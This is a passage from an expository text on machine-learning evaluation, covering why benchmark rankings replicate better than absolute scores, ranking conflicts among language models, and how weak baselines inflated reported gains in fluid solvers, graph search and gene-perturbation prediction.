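Hardt defends the system that grew out of these reforms, in which developers may train their models however they like and the test set determines the ranking. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual complaints, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and narrow goals. He also accepts that researchers ignored the statisticians' advice to lock test sets away, and instead put them online for everyone to reuse repeatedly. But he argues that models tested on new data keep their rankings, although their scores change. He therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

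Test scores can be wrong and still rank models correctly. Suppose the labels of 30% of test images are replaced with random ones from 1,000 classes. A model that is actually right on 80% of images will score about 56%, and one that is right on 70% will score about 49%. Both scores are far too low, but the better model still ranks first. The order could change only if the wrong labels happened to match one model's answers more than the other's.

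In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether this happens in practice. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and hired workers on the same online labour market to check the labels. This gave them 10,000 new images. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the original source, and two graduate students did the work of the original labellers. They then ran existing models, some almost a decade old, on both the old and new images.

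Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order hardly changed. Five of the ImageNet models show the pattern:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
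| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

On ImageNet, a straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

$$\text{new} \approx 1.11 \times \text{original} - 20.2\%.$$

The slope was above 1, so a lead of ten points on the old images became a lead of about eleven on the new ones. For CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. But small leads did not always hold. PNASNet and NASNet, at the top of the table, were less than half a point apart on the old images and swapped places on the new ones.

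Recht and colleagues split the rise in error into three parts. With $\hat{R}$ for the error on a test set and $R$ for the expected error on the source behind it,

$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - \hat{R}_{\text{old}} = (\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) + (R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}}) + (R_{\text{old}} - \hat{R}_{\text{old}}).$$

With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one percentage point either way. Tuning to the old test set does not appear to be the main cause, because later models lost less accuracy even though their developers had longer to tune. AlexNet, from 2012, fell by 12.5 points and the later PNASNet by 10.7. That leaves a difference between the two sources of images. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

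Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of this difference to a statistical bias in how the new images were matched to the old. The matching relied on how often human labellers agreed that an image showed the named object. Remeasuring this agreement and correcting for the bias explained all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop. This makes the models look less fragile, but it is another reason to distrust absolute scores, since a subtle flaw in choosing the images can move them by about eight points.

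The rebuilt test sets were as similar to the originals as possible. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) instead built *ImageNot*, a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it. It has the same number of classes, 1,000, with 1,000 images in each, but none of the classes appear in ImageNet. They selected the images from a collection of more than five billion captioned web images by using a text-only model to compare each caption with the definition of the class, and no person checked the labels.

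Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network designs on ImageNot from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. This tested whether the designs themselves were better, whereas Recht and colleagues had tested finished models, which might have shared some advantage from training on ImageNet. The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot and from 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so on both datasets the best design was right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet, the worst. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that researchers could have made much the same progress with a different dataset, even one with noisy labels.

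However, the experiment compared only influential designs that marked a notable shift, so it provides little evidence about close rivals. The paper also cites earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues in which rankings did not repeat cleanly on some smaller and older datasets, although accuracy there still correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) present more serious counter-evidence in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* They evaluated models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for practical problems, such as classifying satellite or wildlife camera images. On several of the six, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better. For some tasks, altering the training images to add variety helped when a better network design did not. So a ranking that holds across two very different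 collections of web images can still be a poor guide to choosing a model for wildlife cameras.

### What a ranking supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka explain why rankings have stronger support than scores by distinguishing the conclusions people draw from a benchmark. Each conclusion requires its own conditions to hold, and the more ambitious conclusions generally depend on the less ambitious ones.

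| Inference | What the evaluator concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model's error or rank on the test set holds for new inputs from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, are independent draws from one source, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It also holds on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and sources; scores on one measure are informative about other measures |
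| Conceptualization | It holds for the task in general, such as classifying images | The benchmark problem describes the task; the data represent its classes; the measure reflects success at it |
| Predictability | The best error any model achieved is the best achievable | The models are diverse and the data plentiful; the data include the relevant features |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

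A model's error rate on ImageNet does not carry over to other benchmarks. Even on a careful copy of ImageNet, it changes by more than ten percentage points. A ranking carries over as long as the models stay in the same order, and in most of the image studies they did. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept ImageNet as a measure of engineering progress in image classification, but not as a measure of how often a model will be wrong elsewhere.

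The remaining conditions apply to rankings too, and ImageNet meets some of them only partly. Its organisers added 90 dog breeds to make the test harder, so recognising dogs counts for more than it would for most users. About 20% of its images have several plausible labels, but each image is given only one. To compensate, the original competition let a model make five guesses. Under that rule, a model shown a miniature schnauzer gets full marks for guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", but none for guessing two other schnauzers, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the mailbox and sign are in the picture. When experts supplied several labels per image, the order of the models stayed largely the same but the gaps between them shrank.

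Rankings can also be unreliable about which model is best. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used surveys of about 4,200 American families to predict how the children were doing at age 15. The organisers later drew new test sets at random from the evaluation data and ranked the models again. For school grades, the winner changed in more than half of these draws. All the models were about equally poor, so small chance differences in which families were drawn determined the order.

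### Language models and unequal preparation

The networks that Salaudeen and Hardt compared all learned from the same images. But language models train on huge and often secret collections of text from the web, which may contain much more material resembling one benchmark than another. Hardt compares this to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a stronger one has not.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much language-model rankings conflict. They tested 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau. This takes every pair of models, counts the pairs $C$ that both benchmarks put in the same order and the pairs $D$ that they put in opposite orders, and computes

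$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.52, which means that two typical benchmarks ranked roughly 440 of the 1,830 possible pairs of the 61 models in opposite orders. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of only 0.55.

Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same preparation for each test. They fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on the benchmark's own training examples, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. The average tau rose to 0.76, which halved the number of conflicting pairs to about 220. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and tau between the two mathematics benchmarks reached 0.84.

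To check whether fine-tuning itself had made the models more alike, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning. They used articles and papers from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. For models not already trained to follow instructions, the ranking by prediction nearly matched the benchmark ranking after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78, so fine-tuning seems to reveal a difference that was already there. The check is much weaker for models that had been trained to follow instructions, where the average tau was only 0.51.

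The models also ranged in size from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and models that far apart in size are easy to rank. After fine-tuning, a single number per model accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, and that number rose with the computation used in the original training. Choosing between two large models of similar cost, as a buyer might, is harder than most of the 1,830 comparisons.

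Fine-tuning models before comparing them shows which would be best after adaptation. A company needs to know this if it plans to train a model further on its own documents. Someone who will use a chatbot as it comes needs the ordinary test, despite its conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues recommend using both, but some commercial providers do not easily allow fine-tuning, and many newer benchmarks come without training examples.

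### When a weak model changes the winner

When benchmarks conflict, people often combine many of them into one table. In his Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Hardt warns that adding a weak model to such a table can change how the top models rank.

Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five, and B beats A on the other two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then model C is added, which comes last on the first three tasks but between B and A on the other two. A drops from second place to third on those two tasks, and its average rank worsens to 1.8. B's average is still 1.6, so B now leads, even though neither A nor B has changed and C lost to B on every task.

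Elections have the same problem, with voters in place of tasks. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, every rule for combining rankings has at least one of three flaws: the order of two candidates can depend on how voters rank a third, a single voter decides everything, or the rule sometimes overrules a unanimous preference. Averaging raw scores avoids the first flaw, because C's scores do not affect the averages of A and B. But a task with scores from 20 to 90 then has far more influence than one with scores from 80 to 85, even if the second task matters more to the user.

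The more the models' order varies from task to task, the more easily such reversals can occur. If A had beaten B on all five tasks, adding a third model could not have put B ahead on average rank. An evaluator who wants a table to cover many skills therefore has to accept a less stable order or report the tasks separately.

### The best of a bad lot

Even a perfectly stable ranking covers only the models that someone has built and entered. In his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a similar worry about inference to the best explanation, the rule that we should believe whichever hypothesis explains the evidence best. Scientists can apply the rule only to the hypotheses they have thought of, and, as he put it, "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot". To believe the winner, we must already believe that the truth is more likely than not to be among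 the candidates, and comparing them with each other doesn't support that belief. Van Fraassen added that there are probably many theories nobody has formulated that would explain the evidence just as well, and that most of them are false.

Van Fraassen considered several replies. One is that evolution may have given people a talent for thinking of the right hypotheses. He answered that natural selection rewards short-term survival, which is no sign of a talent for finding true theories. Another is that we have to choose something, so we may as well choose the best. He answered that being forced to choose can give us a reason to act on a theory without making it worthy of belief.

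Peter Lipton gave a deeper reply in a 1993 paper, *Is the Best Good Enough?* He argued that scientists rank new theories using background theories, and could not do so reliably unless those background theories were mostly close to the truth. Scientists had chosen the background theories in the same way, as the best of the candidates available at the time. So if scientists rank theories reliably, their candidates must often have included one close to the truth. Lipton also pointed out that a scientist can compare a theory with its own negation, which guarantees that one of the candidates is true. Theo Kuipers instead suggested concluding only that the best theory is closer to the truth than its known rivals.

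A model ranking is already the modest kind of claim that Kuipers recommends. "A makes fewer mistakes than B" can be true even when both are terrible, so van Fraassen's objection doesn't apply to the ranking itself. It applies when someone concludes that a model is good because it ranks first. A postal service would make this mistake if it bought a postcode reader for being the best on the market, when that reader read only 60% of postcodes correctly. The service doesn't have to choose any of the machines, since it can keep its human sorters.

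Lipton's point about background theories is little help to the postal service, because a benchmark ranks models by counting how many answers match the labels, and people can count reliably without knowing how to build a good model. His point about comparing a theory with its negation is more useful. The equivalent for a model is to check whether its error is below a fixed limit, such as 1%. A test set can be used to check this for inputs from its own source, whatever other models exist. But the result is an absolute score, the kind of result that did not repeat when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet. A buyer who needs to know whether the error is below 1% should therefore test the model on examples from where it will be used.

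The objection is strongest when people treat the best result so far as the best possible. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models in the Fragile Families Challenge scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Some researchers asked whether this meant such outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that the 160 models were fairly diverse but all learned from the same few thousand families, with nearly 13,000 recorded features for each. Interviewers later spoke to 40 of the children and their families and found facts missing from the data. One girl had better grades than the models predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. None of the 160 models had that information, so comparing them could not show how well a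 model that had it would predict her grades.

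## Choosing the alternative

The Fragile Families scores of 0.23 and 0.19 are already comparisons, because guessing the average for every family would score zero. The same predictions would get different scores if a different rule were set to zero, so an evaluator's choice of baseline partly determines the result.

### The skill score

Forecasters often express such a comparison as a skill score:

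$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{model error}}{\text{reference error}}.$$

The reference error is the baseline's error on the same test set. A perfect model scores 1, a model as good as the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's temperature with an average squared error of 8. A rule that always predicts the average for the date has an error of 10, so the model's skill relative to that rule is $1 - 8/10 = +0.20$. A rule that predicts tomorrow will be like today has an error of 7.5, which makes the model's skill $1 - 8/7.5 \approx -0.07$. The developer could truthfully report either that the model cuts the error by a fifth or that it does worse than assuming nothing will change. A skill score is therefore incomplete without a named reference.

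### What beating each baseline shows

The weakest baseline is chance. A model that beats random guessing has found some connection between the inputs and the labels, but the connection may be slight. When one answer is much more common than the others, the evaluator should also try giving that answer every time, like the model that never reports cancer. This baseline can be hard to beat. *Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues, 2024) re-examines five published studies of clinical prediction. In one, a model predicts which patients will die within 90 days of surgery for stomach cancer, with an accuracy of just over 84%. Only 8.8% of the patients died, so predicting that everyone survives would be 91.2% accurate. That rule would be useless to a surgeon because it finds none of the deaths, while the model finds about 43%. The comparison shows that accuracy was the wrong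 measure for this task.

For anything that develops over time or responds to a treatment, the next baseline is to predict no change, meaning that tomorrow will be like today or that the treatment will do nothing. If the present state rarely changes much, a model can get a small error by copying it. Beating this baseline shows that the model predicts some of the change.

A properly tuned simple rule is harder to beat. In medicine this is often logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability. Beating it partly justifies a complex model's extra complexity, but Wolfrath and colleagues found that published models often didn't beat it. One, a large ensemble of decision trees, predicted COVID-19 test results from eight yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient had a fever. Logistic regression did about equally well, which is unsurprising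 because eight yes-or-no facts have only 256 possible combinations.

In another case, a transformer for diagnosing heart disease beat logistic regression by 90% to 87%. The test set was a tenth of a 303-patient dataset, so the difference was about one patient. On patients from other hospitals, logistic regression was ahead by 74% to 70%.

Beating the best established method shows an advance for the field, provided the evaluator has found that method and run it well. Beating the system now in use, which may be an old program or a person, shows that the organisation using it would gain by switching, at least on the chosen measure. These two baselines can differ greatly in performance. A hospital that still uses a crude scoring chart might benefit from a model that specialists would consider ten years out of date. A model that beats the best established method might add nothing for a hospital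 whose current system already does well on its own patients.

Baselines don't always rank in the same order. A tuned simple rule is sometimes the best established method, and a system in use can perform worse than predicting no change. Reporting several baselines is safer than guessing which one will be hardest to beat.

### Neural networks for fluid equations

Engineers predict the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations, which relate how quantities such as speed and pressure change over time to how they vary from place to place. A standard solver divides space into a grid and time into small steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained networks on the output of such solvers to get approximate answers faster, and have reported large speedups.

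McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its cost with that of a standard method. They found 82. In 76 the network won, in four it lost, and in two the result was similar or mixed. McGreivy and Hakim then checked the 76 wins against two rules:

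1. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
2. The standard method must be an efficient one for that equation.

A speed comparison between a network and a solver should account for accuracy, because the solver that produced the training data is usually more accurate than the network that learned from it. The solver's user could get a rougher answer much sooner by choosing a coarser grid, and if accuracy didn't count, that would pass for a large speedup. The comparison should also use an efficient solver, because an efficient method can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one. Choosing an efficient method takes expertise that machine-learning researchers often lack.

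Of the 76 comparisons, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, 2 were doubtful and 14 were fair. Among the 60, 25 used an inefficient standard method and the other 35 broke only the first rule.

The most cited of the 76 articles introduced the Fourier neural operator, a network that represents a flow partly as a sum of waves. The article reported a speedup of up to a thousandfold. The network took 0.005 seconds, while the standard solver took 2.2 seconds on a grid of 256 × 256 points. McGreivy and Hakim instead ran an efficient solver on a grid of 7 × 7 cells, with a small polynomial in each cell, which was enough to match the network's accuracy. The network on a graphics processor was about seven times faster than this solver on a laptop.

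They repeated ten comparisons in this way:

| Equation | Published result for the network | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow, 2D (Fourier neural operator) | 1,000× faster | 7× faster |
| Incompressible flow, 2D | 1,000× faster | 7× faster |
| Incompressible flow, 2D | 80× faster | slightly slower |
| Advection, 1D | 24× faster | 10× slower |
| Burgers' equation, 1D | 4–8× fewer unknowns | 2–4× fewer unknowns |
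| Burgers' equation, 1D | 1,000× faster | 10× slower |
| Burgers' equation, 1D | 22–75× faster | 4–10× slower |
| Burgers' and wave equations, 1D | much faster | 1,000× slower |
| Poisson's equation, 2D | 2–3× faster | 1,000× slower |
| Poisson's equation, 2D | 12× faster | 35–500× slower |

The network did worse than the alternative in seven of the ten. These were mostly highly cited articles on one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes, for which mathematicians have very fast methods, so the proportion may be different for flow around a complicated object.

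McGreivy and Hakim also emailed each article's authors to check whether they had misapplied the rules. They received 15 replies about 23 articles. Seven agreed and suggested improvements, two added information and six disagreed. The replies led them to change six of the 76 entries and one of the ten reproductions. The count of 60 still depends on two specialists' judgment about which methods are efficient, though they counted a comparison as passing when they were unsure.

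Second, they found that researchers rarely report results in which a network loses. Of 232 abstracts that described positive or negative results, all from articles citing one well-known paper in the field, 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both, and none gave only negative ones. They also found articles that gave running times for some equations but not others, or compared with a strong baseline in the text and a weaker one in the abstract.

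They then examined 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy the equation. Specialists know that these networks are much slower than standard solvers on such problems, often taking hours where a solver takes seconds or minutes. Only seven of the 60 articles reported relative efficiency, five of them in the abstract. Among the 76 winning articles, 61 reported it in the abstract. This contrast exaggerates the bias, because McGreivy and Hakim included only articles that compared efficiency in the group of 76, but did not require this of the 60. Still, 53 articles omitted a known weakness, which is evidence of selective reporting. McGreivy and Hakim describe these findings as evidence of bias rather than proof, and attribute the bias partly to the rewards for publishing positive results.

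### Later comparisons at equal accuracy

The more recent *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) applies the first rule from the start and gets a more favourable result for networks, though not a thousandfold speedup. It compares neural operators with well-chosen standard solvers on three problems, running each method at several settings and plotting its running time against its error. The networks were faster on all three problems at low to moderate accuracy, but the standard solvers were faster on all three at high accuracy.

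One problem was the flow of fluid through rock. At the same error, the standard solver needed far less arithmetic than the network, but the network was slightly faster on an ordinary processor and about ten times faster again on a GPU, because its calculations suit that hardware. The standard solver ran on only one processor core, so part of the network's speed advantage comes from the equipment. The network also could not become much more accurate. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 8,000 examples reduced its error from 0.92% to 0.49%, and a larger network reached only 0.47%. With a standard solver, the user can keep reducing the error by refining the grid.

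On another problem, predicting the pressure on a car's surface, the network's error was about 12% to 13.5%. OpenFOAM, a program widely used in industry, took about half an hour on 256 processor cores to reach an error of 12%. The network avoids most of this work because it predicts only the surface pressure, while OpenFOAM calculates the flow throughout the surrounding air. The two error figures are not strictly comparable, since Huang and Stuart measured them against different reference solutions.

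They also left out the cost of training, on the assumption that an engineer will use the network so often that this cost becomes negligible. McGreivy and Hakim give a formula for how often that is. If a standard solver takes time $t_B$ per problem and the network is $s$ times faster at equal accuracy, the network repays its costs after

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{t_B\,(1 - 1/s)}$$

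problems, where the two costs are the times needed to generate the training data and to train. If these add up to 100 hours, the solver takes 10 seconds and the network is seven times faster, $N$ is 42,000. A car maker searching through designs might reach that number, but someone who needs a few hundred solutions should use the solver.

Some networks never break even on computation. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) reports a rerun of a published neural solver whose original evaluation did not compare it with a standard method. The network would break even after about 16 million problems if only its own calculation for each problem were counted, but never if every step from start to finish were counted. The rerun also gave errors 2 to 40 times higher than the published ones on every non-trivial case.

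Equal accuracy also depends on what the evaluator treats as the truth. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, trained networks only on the output of a coarse solver, then measured both the networks and the solver against a much more accurate reference. They divided the network's error by the solver's, which gives 1 minus the skill score with the coarse solver as baseline. In some settings this ratio was below 1, meaning the network was more accurate than the solver it had learned to imitate. This can happen because a solver's errors follow regular patterns, and a network with a different structure may not reproduce them all. An evaluator who treated the coarse solver as the truth would have counted these improvements as errors.

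### Independent sets and the greedy rule

The baseline matters even more in many search problems because no one knows the best answer, whereas fluid equations have a standard answer to compare results against.

A graph is a collection of points, called nodes, with edges connecting some of them. An independent set is a group of nodes with no edge between any two. If the nodes are exams, and an edge connects two exams that share a student, an independent set is a group of exams that can take place at the same time. Anyone can check that a set is independent and count its nodes. The maximum independent set problem is to find the largest such set, and no known method solves it quickly on every graph.

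A simple greedy rule gives a reasonable answer:

1. Choose the node with the fewest neighbours and add it to the set.
2. Delete that node and all its neighbours from the graph.
3. Repeat until no nodes remain.

*Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) observes that most papers on AI methods for this problem leave out the greedy rule as a baseline. The paper compares the greedy rule with four learned methods, two that use a GPU without learning, and two versions of KaMIS, a classical program that improves its sets by repeatedly adding and removing nodes. The classical methods ran on a single processor thread with at most 24 hours and 64 GB of memory. Each learned method had up to 96 hours of training on a GPU with 80 GB, and one could use four GPUs. The training sets contained 4,000 graphs, usually of the same type as the test graphs. The greedy rule and the learned methods each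 got 20 attempts per graph, and only the best counted.

On random graphs with 1,000 nodes and an average of 100 neighbours per node, the average set sizes over eight graphs were:

| Method | Type | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| ReduMIS (KaMIS) | classical | 66.63 |
| iSCO | GPU, no learning | 66.50 |
| OnlineMIS (KaMIS) | classical | 64.75 |
| LwD | learned | 63.88 |
| DiffUCO | learned, on other types of graph | 63.55 |
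| LTFT | learned | 60.88 |
| Greedy rule | simple rule | 60.63 |
| PCQO | GPU, no learning | 60.13 |
| DIFUSCO | learned | 55.38 |

LwD closes just over half of the six-node gap between the greedy rule and ReduMIS. A paper could report a 15% improvement by comparing LwD only with DIFUSCO, but would report a loss if it compared LwD only with ReduMIS. The greedy rule fits in three lines, yet it finds larger sets than DIFUSCO, even after Wu and colleagues used a classical search to raise DIFUSCO's average to 57.88.

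LTFT performs almost as well as the greedy rule because it has learned nearly the same rule. It adds one node at a time, and except on the sparser random graphs, it chose a node with the fewest neighbours more than 85% of the time. Without the greedy rule in the table, a reader might have thought LTFT's result of 60.88 showed that it had learned a strategy of its own.

Wu and colleagues used default settings for most methods, and they acknowledge that more tuning might have helped PCQO. It might also have improved the rankings of some learned methods. Their real-world graphs were too easy to show differences between the methods, so the result rests mainly on artificial graphs.

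Learned solvers have improved since. Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, trained a small network that revises its answer over many passes. On random graphs with 700 to 800 nodes, it found larger sets on average than KaMIS with 200 attempts per graph. With 10 attempts it averaged 44.37, slightly below the 44.87 for KaMIS. But RLSA, a sampling method that involves no learning, averaged 45.05 in 0.65 seconds per graph, while the network took 18.7 seconds for its 10 attempts. A learned solver can now beat KaMIS, which outperformed earlier ones, but KaMIS is no longer the best alternative on these graphs.

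The KaMIS result also depends on how long the program may run. Zhang and Swoboda list it at 24 seconds per graph, while Wu and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours. Chen and Li (2026), in *Dual-GNN Multilevel Coarsening for Maximum Independent Set*, used networks to merge nodes into clusters before searching, and report larger sets than ReduMIS on dense graphs of 1,000 and 2,000 nodes. They gave ReduMIS only as much search time as their own method used. That is a fair test for a user who needs an answer within seconds, but it doesn't show which method would find larger sets if both ran overnight. *Differentiable Repairability & Mutations for Scalable Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports another method whose CPU version was on a par with ReduMIS on 61 of 64 graphs.

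### The gene-perturbation dispute

Researchers mostly agree on how to score an answer in fluid mechanics and graph search, but in a recent dispute in biology they disagreed about both the baseline and the score.

Biologists can turn a gene in a cell up or down and then measure how active thousands of other genes become. There are far too many combinations of genes to test in the laboratory, so several groups have trained large networks to predict the results. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven such networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Their first dataset covered 100 genes turned up singly and 124 pairs turned up together. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62. The researchers repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs.

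One baseline predicted no change from untreated cells. The other added up the effects of the two single genes:

$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0,$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the measured activities, on a logarithmic scale, after turning up each gene alone, and $y_0$ is the activity in untreated cells. If one gene raises a reading by 1 and the other raises it by 2, the baseline predicts a rise of 3. It uses no data on pairs at all, yet every network had a substantially higher error.

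The additive rule, by design, can't predict interactions, which are pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their individual effects. Finding interactions is a main reason to use a network. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identified 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, and no network was better at finding them than the no-change baseline.

They also tested predictions of the effects of perturbing single genes that were not perturbed in the training data. In this test, no network consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a baseline that always predicts the average result of the training perturbations. The most accurate method was a linear model that also used data from perturbations in another type of cell.

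Earlier papers had reported success partly because their baselines were easy to beat. One rival network was never designed for unseen genes, and one linear model seems to have been set up so that it predicted no change for them. To avoid making the networks too easy to beat in turn, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to check the code. One group sent a correction, which made its network perform worse. The study covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

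*Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak et al., 2025) examined why predicting the average does so well. It showed that many perturbations shift cells in the same general direction, for example by causing stress. In one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of untreated cells. Predictions are commonly scored by the correlation between predicted and actual changes from untreated cells. The average captures the shared shift, so it gets a high correlation even though it contains nothing specific to any gene.

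Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, pointed to a second cause. Squared error treats thousands of genes equally, but only a few respond to any one perturbation, so a model loses little by getting those few wrong. Their alternative gives the most distinctive genes more weight:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\sum_g w_g\,(d_g - p_g)^2}{\sum_g w_g\,(d_g - m)^2}.$$

Here $d_g$ is how far gene $g$ lies from its average over all perturbed cells, $p_g$ is the prediction of $d_g$, $w_g$ is the gene's weight and $m$ is the weighted average of the $d_g$. This is a skill score whose reference predicts the same shift, $m$, for every gene. A model that predicts the average of all perturbed cells has every $p_g$ equal to 0 and can never score above 0.

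In October 2025, Miller and colleagues replied to the negative findings with *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They compared 13 scores on 14 datasets and concluded that the usual scores were often badly calibrated. On the better-calibrated ones, networks beat the no-change, average and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive rule.

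This answers part of the criticism. A biologist looking for a gene's distinctive effects has good reason to prefer a score that ignores the shared shift. But a score designed to give the average no credit also makes the average easier to beat, so comparing the networks with the additive rule is more informative. The networks beat that rule only sometimes. Viñas Torné and colleagues also blamed the usual scores, but concluded that these scores made the networks look better than they were. When they removed the shared shift, predicting the effects of unseen genes was substantially harder than the published results had suggested.

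*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, may explain how both sides could be right. It introduces baseline saturation, which measures how much of the attainable improvement a simple baseline already achieves for each perturbation. Across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of cases and made little progress on about 30%. Three networks did better than the baselines on these harder cases, predicting which genes would respond and in which direction, but not by how much. A test set made up mostly of easy cases hides this advantage.

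### A floor and a ceiling

Baseline saturation requires a definition of "attainable". Laboratory scientists handle this with controls: a sample that should show no effect and one that should show a clear effect. An evaluator can do the same by scoring an uninformative prediction, which sets a floor, and the best prediction that the data could reasonably support, which sets a ceiling. A model's position between them is

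$$\frac{E_{\text{floor}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{floor}} - E_{\text{ceiling}}},$$

where each $E$ is an error. If the ceiling has an error of zero, this is the ordinary skill score.

The temperature model discussed earlier had an error of 8 against a floor of 10, which gave it a low skill score of 0.20. If measurement noise and chance make an error below 7 unattainable, the model has achieved two thirds of the possible improvement over the floor. The rule that tomorrow will be like today has an error of 7.5 and achieves five sixths, so the model is not worth using even though it is good in absolute terms.

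The two controls also test the score itself. If they get nearly the same result, the score can't distinguish a good model from a useless one. Miller and colleagues used this idea to decide which of their 13 scores to trust.

A ceiling on performance is harder to find than a floor. Mejia and colleagues randomly divided the cells that had received the same perturbation into two halves and used the average of one half to predict the average of the other. This prediction, which they call a technical duplicate, shows how closely a repeat of the experiment would agree with the original. Matching the duplicate is strong evidence that a model is good, but a very good model could do better, because the duplicate's error includes noise from both halves. If random noise gives each half's average a variance of $v$ around the true average, the duplicate's expected squared error is $2v$. A model that predicted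 the true average exactly would have an expected squared error of only $v$.

### Signs of a weak baseline

Most readers can't rerun a paper's experiments, but they can look for warning signs, such as scores copied from earlier papers. A copied score reflects the data, settings and running time of the original experiment, which may differ from those of the new one. Zhang and Swoboda took most of the set sizes for rival methods from the original papers and measured only the running times themselves. They say so, and they mark the methods that were tested on different graphs, which makes the table much easier to judge. Copying can also introduce errors. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) follows the equal-accuracy rule in its own tests, but it cites McGreivy and Hakim for a speedup of 7%, though their reproductions found a factor of 7.

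Another sign of an unfair comparison is a carefully tuned new model next to rivals with default settings. Tuning alone lifted Nielsen's support vector machine above his small network. Wolfrath and colleagues found a similar case in a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19. Only 1.83% of the patients in the data died, and the published evaluation had adjusted the new model for this imbalance but not its rivals. Each model's score was the chance that it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The published model scored about 0.7, while logistic regression scored about 0.83 once Wolfrath and colleagues had given the rare deaths more weight. Readers can check whether researchers state how many settings they tried for each method, and have reason to be suspicious if the statement covers only the researchers' own method.

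Even when every method is well tuned, one may have more time, more attempts or faster hardware than another. There is often no perfectly fair way to equate a GPU with an ordinary processor. A plot of computation against accuracy, like those of Huang and Stuart, lets readers find the point that matches their own computing budget, which a single speedup figure doesn't.

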